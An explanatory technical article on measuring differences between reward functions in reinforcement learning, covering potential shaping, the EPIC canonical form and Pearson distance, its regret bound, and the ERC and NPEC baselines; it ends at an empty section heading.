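# Reward distance metrics (EPIC, DARD and STARC) and their need for the true reward

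## Why is it hard to say how different two reward functions are?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. This defines the task, so an agent trained on a different reward function may learn to do something else. But many changes to a reward function don't affect what the agent should do, while some very small ones reverse it. Comparing the numbers that two reward functions assign is therefore not enough to measure how different they are.

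People increasingly fit reward functions to data, and then need to know how close the result is to the reward they wanted. Three metrics were designed to measure this. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, DARD followed in 2022, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced STARC. All three remove differences that don't affect behaviour, then compare what is left. They also need a second reward function to compare with, ideally the true one, but people usually learn a reward from data because they cannot write the true one down.

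### The setting

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule giving the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a, s') gives a number to each such transition. The last ingredient is a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Along a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, the return is

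R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the trajectory never ends.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Its expected return is the average return over the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Regret is an optimal policy's expected return minus that of the agent's policy, both measured by the true reward. If an optimal policy would get 10 and the agent's policy gets 7, the regret is 3.

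In Go or an Atari game a designer can write down a suitable reward. For driving a car, or anything else involving people, that is much harder, so researchers learn the reward instead. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. The other common source is comparisons, and McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, describe the usual recipe. The agent acts, a labeller sees two short segments of its behaviour and picks the better one, the reward model adjusts to make those picks likely, and the agent trains some more on the adjusted reward. The link between rewards and picks is the Bradley–Terry model. Writing R(σ) for the sum of rewards along a segment σ,

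P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)).

A lead of 1 in total reward gives a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent.

Neither demonstrations nor comparisons determine the reward uniquely. The function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, because the constant cancels. So even with perfect data, we shouldn't expect a learned reward to have the same values as the true one.

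### Training a policy and watching it

The traditional way to judge a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of a policy in its environment. On a benchmark, where the true reward is available, the evaluator uses it to score the rollouts. Otherwise, a person inspects them.

Judging a reward function by the behaviour it produces is appealing, since good behaviour is the point of having a reward. But it takes a lot of computation, because each evaluation requires a full training run. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) note in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* that even running a policy can be slow or risky for humanoid robots or computationally demanding physics simulators.

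Rollouts use a lot of resources, but a bigger problem is that they test the reward and the training algorithm together. When the result is bad, it is often unclear which of them failed, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). Gleave and colleagues use the term false negative for a reward that matches what the user wants but looks bad because training went wrong. The result also depends on how long training runs. In a glucose-monitoring task described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a repaired reward could train new policies to near-optimal performance, but performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair process had used. An experimenter who stopped early would have judged the reward differently from one who kept training.

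False positives are worse because nothing looks wrong. Suppose an agent can reach states A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The agent learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last, so it goes to A, as the user wanted. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the state the user likes least. The earlier rollouts could not have revealed this mistake, because the agent never had to choose between B and C.

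Gleave and colleagues give a second case with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move goes where the agent intends, the two have the same optimal policy, and the rollout method could wrongly treat them as equivalent. If the floor is slippery, their optimal policies differ. The best policy under Cliff then takes a penalty of 1 to walk along the top row, away from cells where a slip would bring a penalty of 4.

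Both examples were constructed, but the same thing happens with learned rewards. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on images of a small grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. They fitted the model directly to the true reward values, which is about the easiest form of reward learning. The model learned, roughly, to output 0 if a goal block is visible in the next image and 1 if none is. This works because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Policies trained on this reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the real one, even after the researchers added a second goal block that badly distorted the model's outputs. But if the grid contained an object that deleted the goal blocks when touched, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to it and earn a true return of zero.

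A learned reward can even fail in the environment where it was learned. When a reward is learned from comparisons, it is trained alongside a policy, and evaluators have mostly looked at that policy. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the learned reward and used it to train a fresh policy from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the fresh policies worse, so the original policy's good performance did not show that the reward could train another one. They hypothesise that a well-trained policy mostly generates good behaviour for the labeller to compare, so the reward model learns little about the bad behaviour that a new policy starts with.

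*CriticHack* (2026) describes a variant in robotics, where learned rewards score a robot's behaviour from camera images. People commonly trust such a reward if it separates successes from failures and if the success rate rises during training. Both checks can pass even when training also makes the robot act on the wrong object more often. Most early failures score low because they make little progress. Handling the wrong object scores higher because it looks like progress, so training replaces low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-object failures.

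Checking that a reward separates successes from failures is a form of test-set evaluation. Skalse and colleagues object to such evaluation in general, because accuracy on a test set holds for the data in the set, and optimising the reward moves the agent away from that data. They also object that rollouts are a purely empirical method, so they can't be used to prove anything about a reward learning algorithm in advance, though this matters more to theorists than to engineers. These problems make it attractive to compare the two reward functions directly, without a policy.

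### Subtracting one reward from the other

The simplest direct comparison is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two functions over all transitions. This distance can be large when the two functions rank policies the same way and small when they rank them differently.

The numerical gap between two reward functions can be a poor guide to how differently they rank policies. If a reward R is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, then R and 100R differ by 99 at the goal, and a larger multiplier would widen the gap without limit. But multiplying a reward by any positive number, known as positive scaling, multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R differ by 0.002 at the goal and by nothing anywhere else, so the L2 distance between them is tiny, but the best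 policy for one is the worst for the other. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that εR and −εR can be made as close as one wants by shrinking ε, yet they order all policies oppositely unless R is constant.

Differences in scale are easy to remove by dividing each reward function by its own overall size before subtracting. R and 100R then coincide, while εR and −εR end up as far apart as possible. Another kind of change is harder to handle because this division doesn't remove it.

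### Changes that never alter the best policy

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping, but the bonuses can encourage the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which an agent rides a bicycle along a row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To get the agent to the goal faster, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards it. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm's learning cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point for much the same reason.

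The cure is to charge for the way back what the bonus paid for the way forward. A step back then costs 4, the round trip nets −2, and that is what it cost before anyone added a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this into a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Choose any function Φ of states, called a potential, and add to the reward of each transition the term

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

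This is potential shaping. To see why it is harmless, add up what it contributes to the return over three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps, the sum collapses to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, and the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the route.

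In tasks that end, the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish by itself, so these tasks need an extra condition. The standard one is that Φ is zero at every terminal state (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any additive change that is not potential shaping, there is at least one reward function and environment where no policy that was optimal before the change is optimal after it. The 1999 proof assumes that nothing is known about the environment's dynamics, so any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds when a good deal is known about the dynamics, for instance that the environment is a grid with no teleporting, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches. When the dynamics are known exactly,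 other changes also preserve the optimal policies, including the S'-redistribution that STARC takes into account.

Because of potential shaping, subtracting one reward function from another can give a misleading measure of their difference, even after rescaling. R and −R order policies oppositely, but if both are shaped with the same enormous potential, the shaping term dominates, and the two functions are nearly identical once each is divided by its size. Subtraction can also make equivalent rewards look like opposites, as happens when two copies of R are shaped with enormous potentials of opposite sign, even though both still order policies the same way.

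Equivalent rewards can still differ in how easy they are to learn from. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on small navigation tasks, changing only the reward. In a task with lava to avoid, a potential based on the shortest path to the goal sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled early deaths. In another task, where the agent could see only a five-by-five area of cells, some runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Apart from a small effect of the time limit, all these rewards agree on which policies are best, so anyone grading them by rollouts would have accepted some and wrongly rejected others. The experiments also included a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, and none of its 20 runs learned the task.

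Putting shaping and scaling together gives the definition of equivalence that EPIC uses. For a fixed set of states, set of actions and discount factor, two bounded reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent if there is a positive number λ and a bounded potential Φ such that, for every transition,

R₂(s, a, s') = λR₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The definition of equivalence doesn't need to mention adding a constant c to every reward, because when γ is below 1 this is the same as shaping with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) everywhere. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for every starting distribution and every transition rule. This standard is deliberately strict, so Path and Cliff count as different even though they have the same optimal policies on a dry floor. It also groups together functions that look very different. Gleave and colleagues draw two rewards for their small grid, Sparse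 and Dense, with quite different numbers in the cells, although one is a scaled and shaped copy of the other.

### What a distance should do

A distance between reward functions should be zero for equivalent ones, so it should be a pseudometric rather than a metric. A pseudometric is a function d that is never negative, is symmetric, and satisfies d(x, x) = 0 and the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Unlike a metric, it can also be zero between two different objects.

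The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query, perhaps because each query takes up an expert's time. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in once, within a distance ε of the true reward, and comparing every later candidate with the stand-in instead of querying the true reward again. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward.

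Finding a useful pseudometric that respects equivalence is not straightforward. Gleave and colleagues observe that the smallest L2 distance between any reward equivalent to R₁ and any reward equivalent to R₂ is always zero, so it can't show how different R₁ and R₂ are. The distance is zero because λ can be arbitrarily small, which means every equivalence class contains functions arbitrarily close to the zero reward.

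Being a pseudometric is not enough either. Skalse (2025) calls this a very weak requirement in *STARC*, a blog post on the paper of the same name. A function that gives 0 to equivalent rewards and 1 to all other pairs is a pseudometric, but it is useless because a learned reward is hardly ever exactly equivalent to the true one and would nearly always score 1. The values in between must also be meaningful, and Skalse proposes tying them to regret, so that the distance is small if and only if optimising either reward would lead to similar outcomes.

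## How does EPIC compute a distance between reward functions?

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) rewrites each reward function in a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward. It then measures how strongly the two canonical forms correlate. The canonical form doesn't depend on the environment's transition rule or on where the agent starts.

### Removing the shaping

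Computing the canonical form requires a distribution over states, D_S, and a distribution over actions, D_A, which the evaluator is free to choose. Let S and S' be two independent random states from D_S, and let A be a random action from D_A. Gleave and colleagues define the canonical form of a reward R as

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where E is the average over the random draws. The lower-case letters are fixed, and stand for the transition whose canonical reward we want.

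The formula is easier to read in terms of averages. Write m(s) for E[R(s, A, S')], the average reward for leaving s by a random action and landing in a random state. Write m_avg for the average of m over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm_avg.

Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for every transition out of s. The average m(s) therefore also contains −Φ(s), and subtracting m(s) cancels it. Shaping also adds γΦ(s') to the reward for every transition into s'. The average reward for leaving s', m(s'), contains −Φ(s'), so adding γm(s') cancels γΦ(s'). The term −γm_avg is the same for every transition and ensures that rewards that differ by a constant, such as R and R + 5, have the same canonical form.

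To check that the cancellation is exact, let R' be R shaped with Φ, and let Φ_avg be the average of Φ under D_S. Shaping changes m(s) by γΦ_avg − Φ(s), and it changes m_avg by γΦ_avg − Φ_avg. The total change in the canonical form is therefore

[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ_avg − Φ(s')] − [γΦ_avg − Φ(s)] − γ[γΦ_avg − Φ_avg].

The terms in Φ(s') cancel, and so do the terms in Φ(s). The remaining terms sum to Φ_avg(γ² − γ − γ² + γ), which is zero. So C(R') = C(R) for any D_S and D_A.

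This proof uses the fact that S and S' have the same distribution. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that if they didn't, a residue of γ(E[Φ(S)] − E[Φ(S')]) would remain. That residue is a constant, so it wouldn't affect a correlation. But shaping can change the correlation when the distribution of S' varies from one state to another, because the residue then varies too. The distribution can vary in this way when some of the data are missing.

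The canonical form is a shaped version of R, with potential m(s) + γm_avg/(1 − γ), so it ranks policies exactly as R does. Two rewards with the same canonical form differ only by shaping, because both are shaped versions of that form.

Although the proof works for any D_S and D_A, some choices are more robust than others. Suppose someone changes the reward of a single transition (x, u, x') by 1. Gleave and colleagues show that the correction C adds to R then changes by at most

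(1 + γD_S(x)) · D_A(u) · D_S(x')

on any transition. With nine states, five actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.025, so one wrong value hardly matters. But if D_S puts 90 per cent of its weight on one state and D_A puts 90 per cent on one action, an error of 1 in the reward for staying in that state by that action can move the correction by about 1.5. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions.

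Broad distributions have a drawback, though. S' is drawn from D_S and not from the environment, so m(s) includes transitions that may be impossible, such as crossing a grid in one jump. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. But in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, which introduced DARD, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that a learned reward can be badly wrong on transitions unlike its training data.

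### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, x and y, and two actions, "go to x" and "go to y", with γ = 0.5 and all distributions uniform. The reward R is 1 for moving from x to y and 0 otherwise. Shaping it with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2 adds 0 to x→x, 1 to x→y, −2 to y→x and −1 to y→y. The table also includes a second reward that is 1 for moving from y to x and 0 otherwise.

| | x→x | x→y | y→x | y→y |
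|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R after shaping | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Canonical form of both | −0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canonical form of the rival | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.375 |

For R, the average reward for leaving x is m(x) = 0.5, because half of the random next states are y. For y it is m(y) = 0, and the overall average is 0.25. The canonical reward for x→y is therefore

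1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

For the shaped version, m(x) = 1, m(y) = −1.5 and the overall average is −0.25, so the same transition gets

2 + 0.5 × (−1.5) − 1 − 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.375.

The other three transitions match in the same way. Before canonicalisation the two rewards looked quite different, since R gives 0 for leaving y and the shaped version gives −2.

The canonical form of R also gives y→x a higher reward than y→y, although R gives both zero reward. This makes sense because an agent at y has to return to x before it can earn R's reward again.

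### Correlating the canonical forms

Canonicalisation doesn't remove differences in scale, because multiplying R by 10 multiplies C(R) by 10. EPIC handles these by using a correlation, which doesn't change when either quantity is multiplied by a positive number.

The evaluator chooses a coverage distribution D over transitions. Pick a transition at random from D, and let X be its canonical reward under R_A and Y its canonical reward under R_B. Their correlation is

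ρ = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])] / (σ_X σ_Y),

where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations. The EPIC distance between R_A and R_B is the Pearson distance between X and Y,

D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

In the two-state example, R and its shaped version have identical canonical forms, so ρ = 1 and the distance is 0. Without canonicalisation, their correlation would be 0.88 and their Pearson distance about 0.25. The canonical forms of R and the rival have a correlation of 0.6, which gives a distance of about 0.45. Canonicalisation brings these two rewards closer together, since their raw correlation is −1/3 and their raw distance about 0.82. As long as the agent's actions work, the best policy for both is to keep alternating between x and y, but they look nearly opposite before canonicalisation because they reward different moves.

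R and the rival are still not equivalent. Suppose the environment changes so that the agent can't leave x, and the agent starts at y. R now gives zero reward whatever the agent does, so staying at y forever is optimal for R. It is not optimal for the rival, which gives a reward of 1 for moving to x.

The scale of the Pearson distance takes some getting used to:

| Correlation | 1 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
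|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |

Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, so a distance of 0.5 still means a moderate positive correlation. The square root also stretches the lower end of the scale, so a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Gleave and colleagues found that every reward for running was about 0.71 from every reward for backflipping, whether the two favoured the same direction of movement or opposite ones.

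The square root makes the Pearson distance a pseudometric. When X and Y are shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their average squared difference is 2 − 2ρ, which is four times the squared Pearson distance. The Pearson distance is therefore half of a root-mean-square distance, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. Without the square root, 1 − ρ can violate it. For example, if rewards A and C each have a correlation of 0.71 with B but none with each other, then 1 − ρ is 0.29 from A to B and 0.29 from B to C, but 1 from A to C. The corresponding Pearson distances are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.71, which satisfy the inequality.

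Geometrically, each canonical reward can be treated as a vector with one coordinate per transition, weighted by how likely the transition is. Skalse and colleagues show that the correlation is then the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors, which makes the EPIC distance sin(θ/2). This is half the distance between the vectors after each is divided by its length. EPIC therefore removes the shaping first, then does the rescaling and subtracting that fail on raw rewards.

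This version requires the canonical rewards to average zero over the coverage distribution D. They do when D draws s, a and s' independently, with s and s' from D_S and a from D_A, the same distributions that the canonical form uses. Gleave and colleagues allow other coverage distributions. With those, EPIC is still a pseudometric and gives equivalent rewards a distance of 0, but Skalse and colleagues point out that some of the other theoretical results no longer follow.

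If the coverage distribution includes every transition, a distance of 0 also implies that the rewards are equivalent. A correlation of exactly 1 means that one canonical reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and a constant is a form of shaping. If D_S and D both leave out a state, the reward there has no effect on the distance, so two rewards could differ there and still have a distance of 0. The distance is undefined when a canonical reward is constant, because the formula for ρ then divides by zero. This happens when a reward consists only of shaping.

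### Estimating the distance from samples

With a handful of states, a computer can calculate every average exactly. In larger or continuous environments, Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance from two batches of samples. One batch contains N_V transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution. The other contains N_M pairs (x, u), each made of a state from D_S and an action from D_A. For each transition in the first batch, the estimated canonical reward is

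R(s, a, s') + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s', u, x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s, u, x),

where both sums run over the pairs in the second batch, with x serving as the next state. The estimate leaves out γm_avg because a constant doesn't affect the correlation. The last step is to compute the correlation between the two rewards' estimates over the first batch.

The number of reward evaluations grows with N_V × N_M. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples in each batch, which requires about a billion evaluations but only about 65,000 environment steps. They timed the method on 25 comparisons among five reward functions in PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line. The full version took just under two hours, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals were at most 0.006 wide. A quick version with 4,096 samples per batch took 17 seconds, with intervals at most 0.023 wide. Training policies on the same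 rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, would have taken over four hours.

Computing the EPIC distance requires the evaluator to be able to get the reward for any transition. This is usually possible with a learned reward, which is a program that returns a number for any input, though that number may be unreliable. But it isn't possible when the rewards exist only as labels on recorded transitions. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 different transitions, so most pairs would have no recorded reward.

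Nyanhongo and colleagues show that missing transitions cause errors in the estimated canonical reward. Their example has eight states, one action and γ = 0.5, and the reward is 1 everywhere plus shaping from a random potential of up to 20 in magnitude. A constant plus shaping should have a canonical reward of exactly 0. Over 1,000 random potentials, the estimate for one transition was always 0 when the sample included every transition. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 when about 33 per cent of the transitions were missing, and to 7.36 when about 77 per cent were. The errors arise because the estimator still divides by the full number of pairs, even though it sums fewer rewards. The averages then no longer cancel the shaping, so the estimator can give two equivalent rewards different canonical forms.

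### How much regret a small distance allows

So far, a small distance only means that two canonical rewards correlate strongly. Gleave and colleagues connect this to behaviour with an upper bound on regret. Let π_A be an optimal policy for R_A and π_B an optimal policy for R_B, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Let d be the EPIC distance between the two rewards. The regret from following π_B, as R_A counts it, is at most

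16K‖R_A‖d / (1 − γ).

If R_A is the true reward and R_B a learned one, this limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward perfectly.

The norm ‖R_A‖ is the square root of the average squared reward under the coverage distribution (the root mean square). Because it averages the squared rewards instead of summing them, a reward function with values between −1 and 1 has a norm of at most 1, however many transitions there are.

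The number K measures how well the coverage distribution D covers the transitions the two policies make. At every time step, neither policy may be more than K times as likely to make any transition as D is to sample it. If a policy is certain to make some transition at some time step, and D samples that transition with probability 1/500, then K must be at least 500. If D never samples it, no K is large enough, so there is no bound.

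The proof starts by dividing each canonical reward by its own norm. The EPIC distance d is half the root-mean-square difference between the two rescaled rewards, so that difference is 2d. The average absolute difference is never larger than the root-mean-square difference, so the rescaled rewards differ by at most 2d per transition, on average over D.

The policies may visit transitions where the difference is larger than average, but K limits how much they can concentrate on those transitions. At any time step, the expected difference under either policy is at most 2Kd. The discounted sum over all time steps is therefore at most 2Kd/(1 − γ), so either policy's return can change by at most this much when we score it by the rescaled R_B instead of the rescaled R_A.

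Switching from the rescaled R_A to the rescaled R_B lowers π_A's return by at most 2Kd/(1 − γ). Since π_B is optimal for R_B, its return under the rescaled R_B is at least as high as π_A's. Switching back to the rescaled R_A lowers π_B's return by at most another 2Kd/(1 − γ). So under the rescaled R_A, π_B's return is at most 4Kd/(1 − γ) below π_A's.

To get back to R_A, we undo the rescaling and the shaping. The shaping moves both policies' returns by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. Undoing the rescaling multiplies the gap by the norm of the canonical form C(R_A). C(R_A) is a sum of four terms, each with norm at most ‖R_A‖, so its norm is at most 4‖R_A‖, which gives the factor of 16.

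The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does. Gleave and colleagues prove the same for continuous environments if the rewards vary smoothly and the coverage distribution includes every transition. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. The bound then holds for every transition rule on those states and actions, so unlike a rollout, it also covers untested environments. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound from optimal policies to any pair in which the second policy scores at least as high as the first under R_B, though they argue that regret should not be measured relative to ‖R_A‖.

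As a numerical guarantee, though, the bound is very loose. Take a grid with nine states and five actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.99. K can be as large as 9 × 9 × 5 = 405, and 1/(1 − γ) is 100. The regret is then at most

16 × 405 × 100 × ‖R_A‖d = 648,000 × ‖R_A‖d.

If every reward is 1 or −1, the norm is 1 and returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200. The bound is below 200 only if the distance is below about 0.0003. A sparse reward has a smaller norm, but the distance must still be very small. If one of the 405 transitions has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the norm is about 0.05 and the largest possible regret is 100. The bound is then below 100 only if the distance is below about 0.003, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.99998.

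Even in the two-state example, the bound is far above any possible regret. K is 8, the norm of R is 0.5 and the distance to the rival is 0.45, so the bound is about 57, but no policy can earn more than 4/3 from R. The actual regret is zero because the best policy for the rival is also the best for R.

Much of the bound's looseness comes from K, because the proof must cover the case where the two rewards disagree only on the transitions that the optimal policies use. Gleave and colleagues note that leaving impossible transitions out of D makes K smaller. In a grid where every move goes where the agent intends, only 45 of the 405 transitions are possible, and spreading D evenly over those would reduce the factor from 648,000 to 72,000. But the proof starts from an identity that requires D to match the distributions in the canonical form, and this D would not match them. The proof as written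 therefore does not establish the smaller factor.

### Large distances without any regret

A large EPIC distance doesn't imply that optimising the wrong reward would do any harm. For example, the grid rewards Path and Cliff have different best policies only if moves can slip, yet Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.27 between them, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. They computed the distance exactly, with uniform D_S and D_A and with coverage spread evenly over the 45 state-action pairs. Sparse and Dense, which are equivalent rewards, had a distance of 0.

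If moves never slip, an agent loses nothing by following one reward instead of the other. The distance of 0.27 reflects that the two rewards can lead to different behaviour in some environment, but it doesn't show whether they do so in the environment where the agent will work.

No distance that ignores the environment can bound regret from below in every environment. Gleave and colleagues imagine an environment that sends the agent to a random state at every step, whatever it does. If rewards depend only on the states, all policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero even when the distance between two rewards is positive. A reward that also depended on the action could still favour some policies over others. A distance that takes the transition rule into account can avoid this problem by being 0 in such an environment.

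EPIC can even give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies the same way in every environment. Skalse and colleagues construct two such rewards, which are nonzero only when the agent takes one particular action in one particular state. One gives 1 if the agent then lands in state s₁ and a small amount ε if it lands in s₂, and the other swaps these values. In any given environment, the action has a fixed average reward under each function, so both rank policies higher for taking it earlier and more often. With two states, two actions, uniform distributions, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the EPIC distance between them is about 0.74, slightly more than the distance between unrelated rewards. The two rewards differ only in how they assign value to the possible next states, and EPIC doesn't remove this difference because it removes only differences of shaping and scale.

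## How much does the EPIC distance depend on which transitions are sampled?

The EPIC distance between two reward functions depends on distributions that the evaluator chooses, so a serious error in a learned reward can produce a large distance under one choice and a distance near zero under another. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice matters, using hand-written rewards, learned rewards and one reward designed to fool the metric.

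### What each distribution does

The averages that remove shaping use random states and actions drawn from D_S and D_A, while the correlation uses transitions drawn from the coverage distribution D. The reward for a transition in D affects the correlation directly. If a transition appears only in the averages, its reward usually has a small effect because it is one of many being averaged. States that are in neither D nor D_S have no effect.

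In their larger environments, Gleave and colleagues ran a policy and used its transitions as D. They took the states and actions for the averages from the same transitions, so the comparison excluded any part of the environment that the policy never entered.

Even when D and the averages use the same data, their distributions differ, because the next state in a recorded transition follows from the state and action, while the averages pair states at random. The proof of the regret bound requires these distributions to match, so it doesn't cover distances computed from recorded transitions. Skalse and colleagues say the EPIC paper left this condition "somewhat ambiguous".

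This problem can be fixed by subtracting from each canonical reward its average under D, which Skalse and colleagues note changes neither the distance nor which policies are best. The steps of the regret proof then give a regret bound of 4Kσd/(1 − γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward's canonical form under D. D must still cover the transitions that both optimal policies make.

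In continuous environments, an optimal policy may follow a path that has probability zero under D, and rewards along that path could then change without affecting the distance. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues also assume a limit on how steeply rewards can change between neighbouring transitions. Their bound for continuous environments has an extra term, which grows with that steepness and with how far the optimal policies' transitions lie from the sampled ones.

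### Two simpler distances

Because no earlier method compared reward functions directly, Gleave and colleagues built two baselines. One, episode return correlation (ERC), is the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards give to the same episodes. It is easy to compute and follows an existing practice of plotting one reward's returns against another's.

ERC fails when episodes start in different states, because potential shaping can then change the distance between two rewards without changing which policies are best. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers each return by Φ(s₀), which varies between episodes. Suppose episodes start in X or Y with equal probability, and two rewards have uncorrelated returns with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 from either state. Their ERC distance is 0.71. Shaping both rewards with a potential of 3 at X and −3 at Y raises the correlation to 0.9 and lowers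 the distance to 0.22. Reversing the sign of the potential for one of them raises the distance to 0.97.

The other baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), finds the smallest distance from R_B to any version of R_A produced by positive scaling and shaping. R_B stays fixed because letting both rewards vary would always give zero. NPEC then divides the smallest distance by the one obtained with the zero reward in place of R_A, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

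NPEC respects equivalence, but it isn't always symmetric. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two states, no discounting and an agent that always stays where it is, so shaping has no effect. R_A is 0 in one state and 2 in the other, while R_B is 1 in both. Halving R_A brings it to within 0.5 of R_B, measured by average absolute difference, but no positive multiple of R_B is closer than 1 to R_A. The zero reward is at distance 1 from each, so NPEC is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other.

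A more practical problem is finding the closest version. In large environments, this requires training a neural network to represent the potential, and the training may not find the best one. The same error affects NPEC's denominator, so the ratio can be too low or too high, and sometimes exceeds 1.

### Equivalent rewards in PointMass

In PointMass, an agent moves along a line and tries to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere, and the dense reward is a shaped version of it. Gleave and colleagues used both rewards with and without a penalty for large accelerations. The sparse and dense rewards are equivalent when both include the penalty or both omit it. They sampled transitions from a policy that acted at random.

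EPIC gave both pairs a distance below 0.001. Equivalent rewards should have a distance of 0, but NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37. ERC failed because the starting states were random, and NPEC failed because its search was inaccurate.

NPEC was also slow. It took 31 hours to compute the full set of PointMass distances, compared with 17 seconds for the quick version of EPIC. In a separate timing of 25 comparisons, ERC took 23 minutes. NPEC took a little over eight hours, and its widest 95 per cent confidence interval still spanned 0.32.

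ERC did better in Hopper, where the rewards had similar shaping. Unlike EPIC, it assigned a smaller distance between running and backflipping rewards when both favoured the same direction of movement. Gleave and colleagues suggest ERC can be useful because it is easy to implement, but warn against relying on it alone.

### Learned rewards in PointMaze

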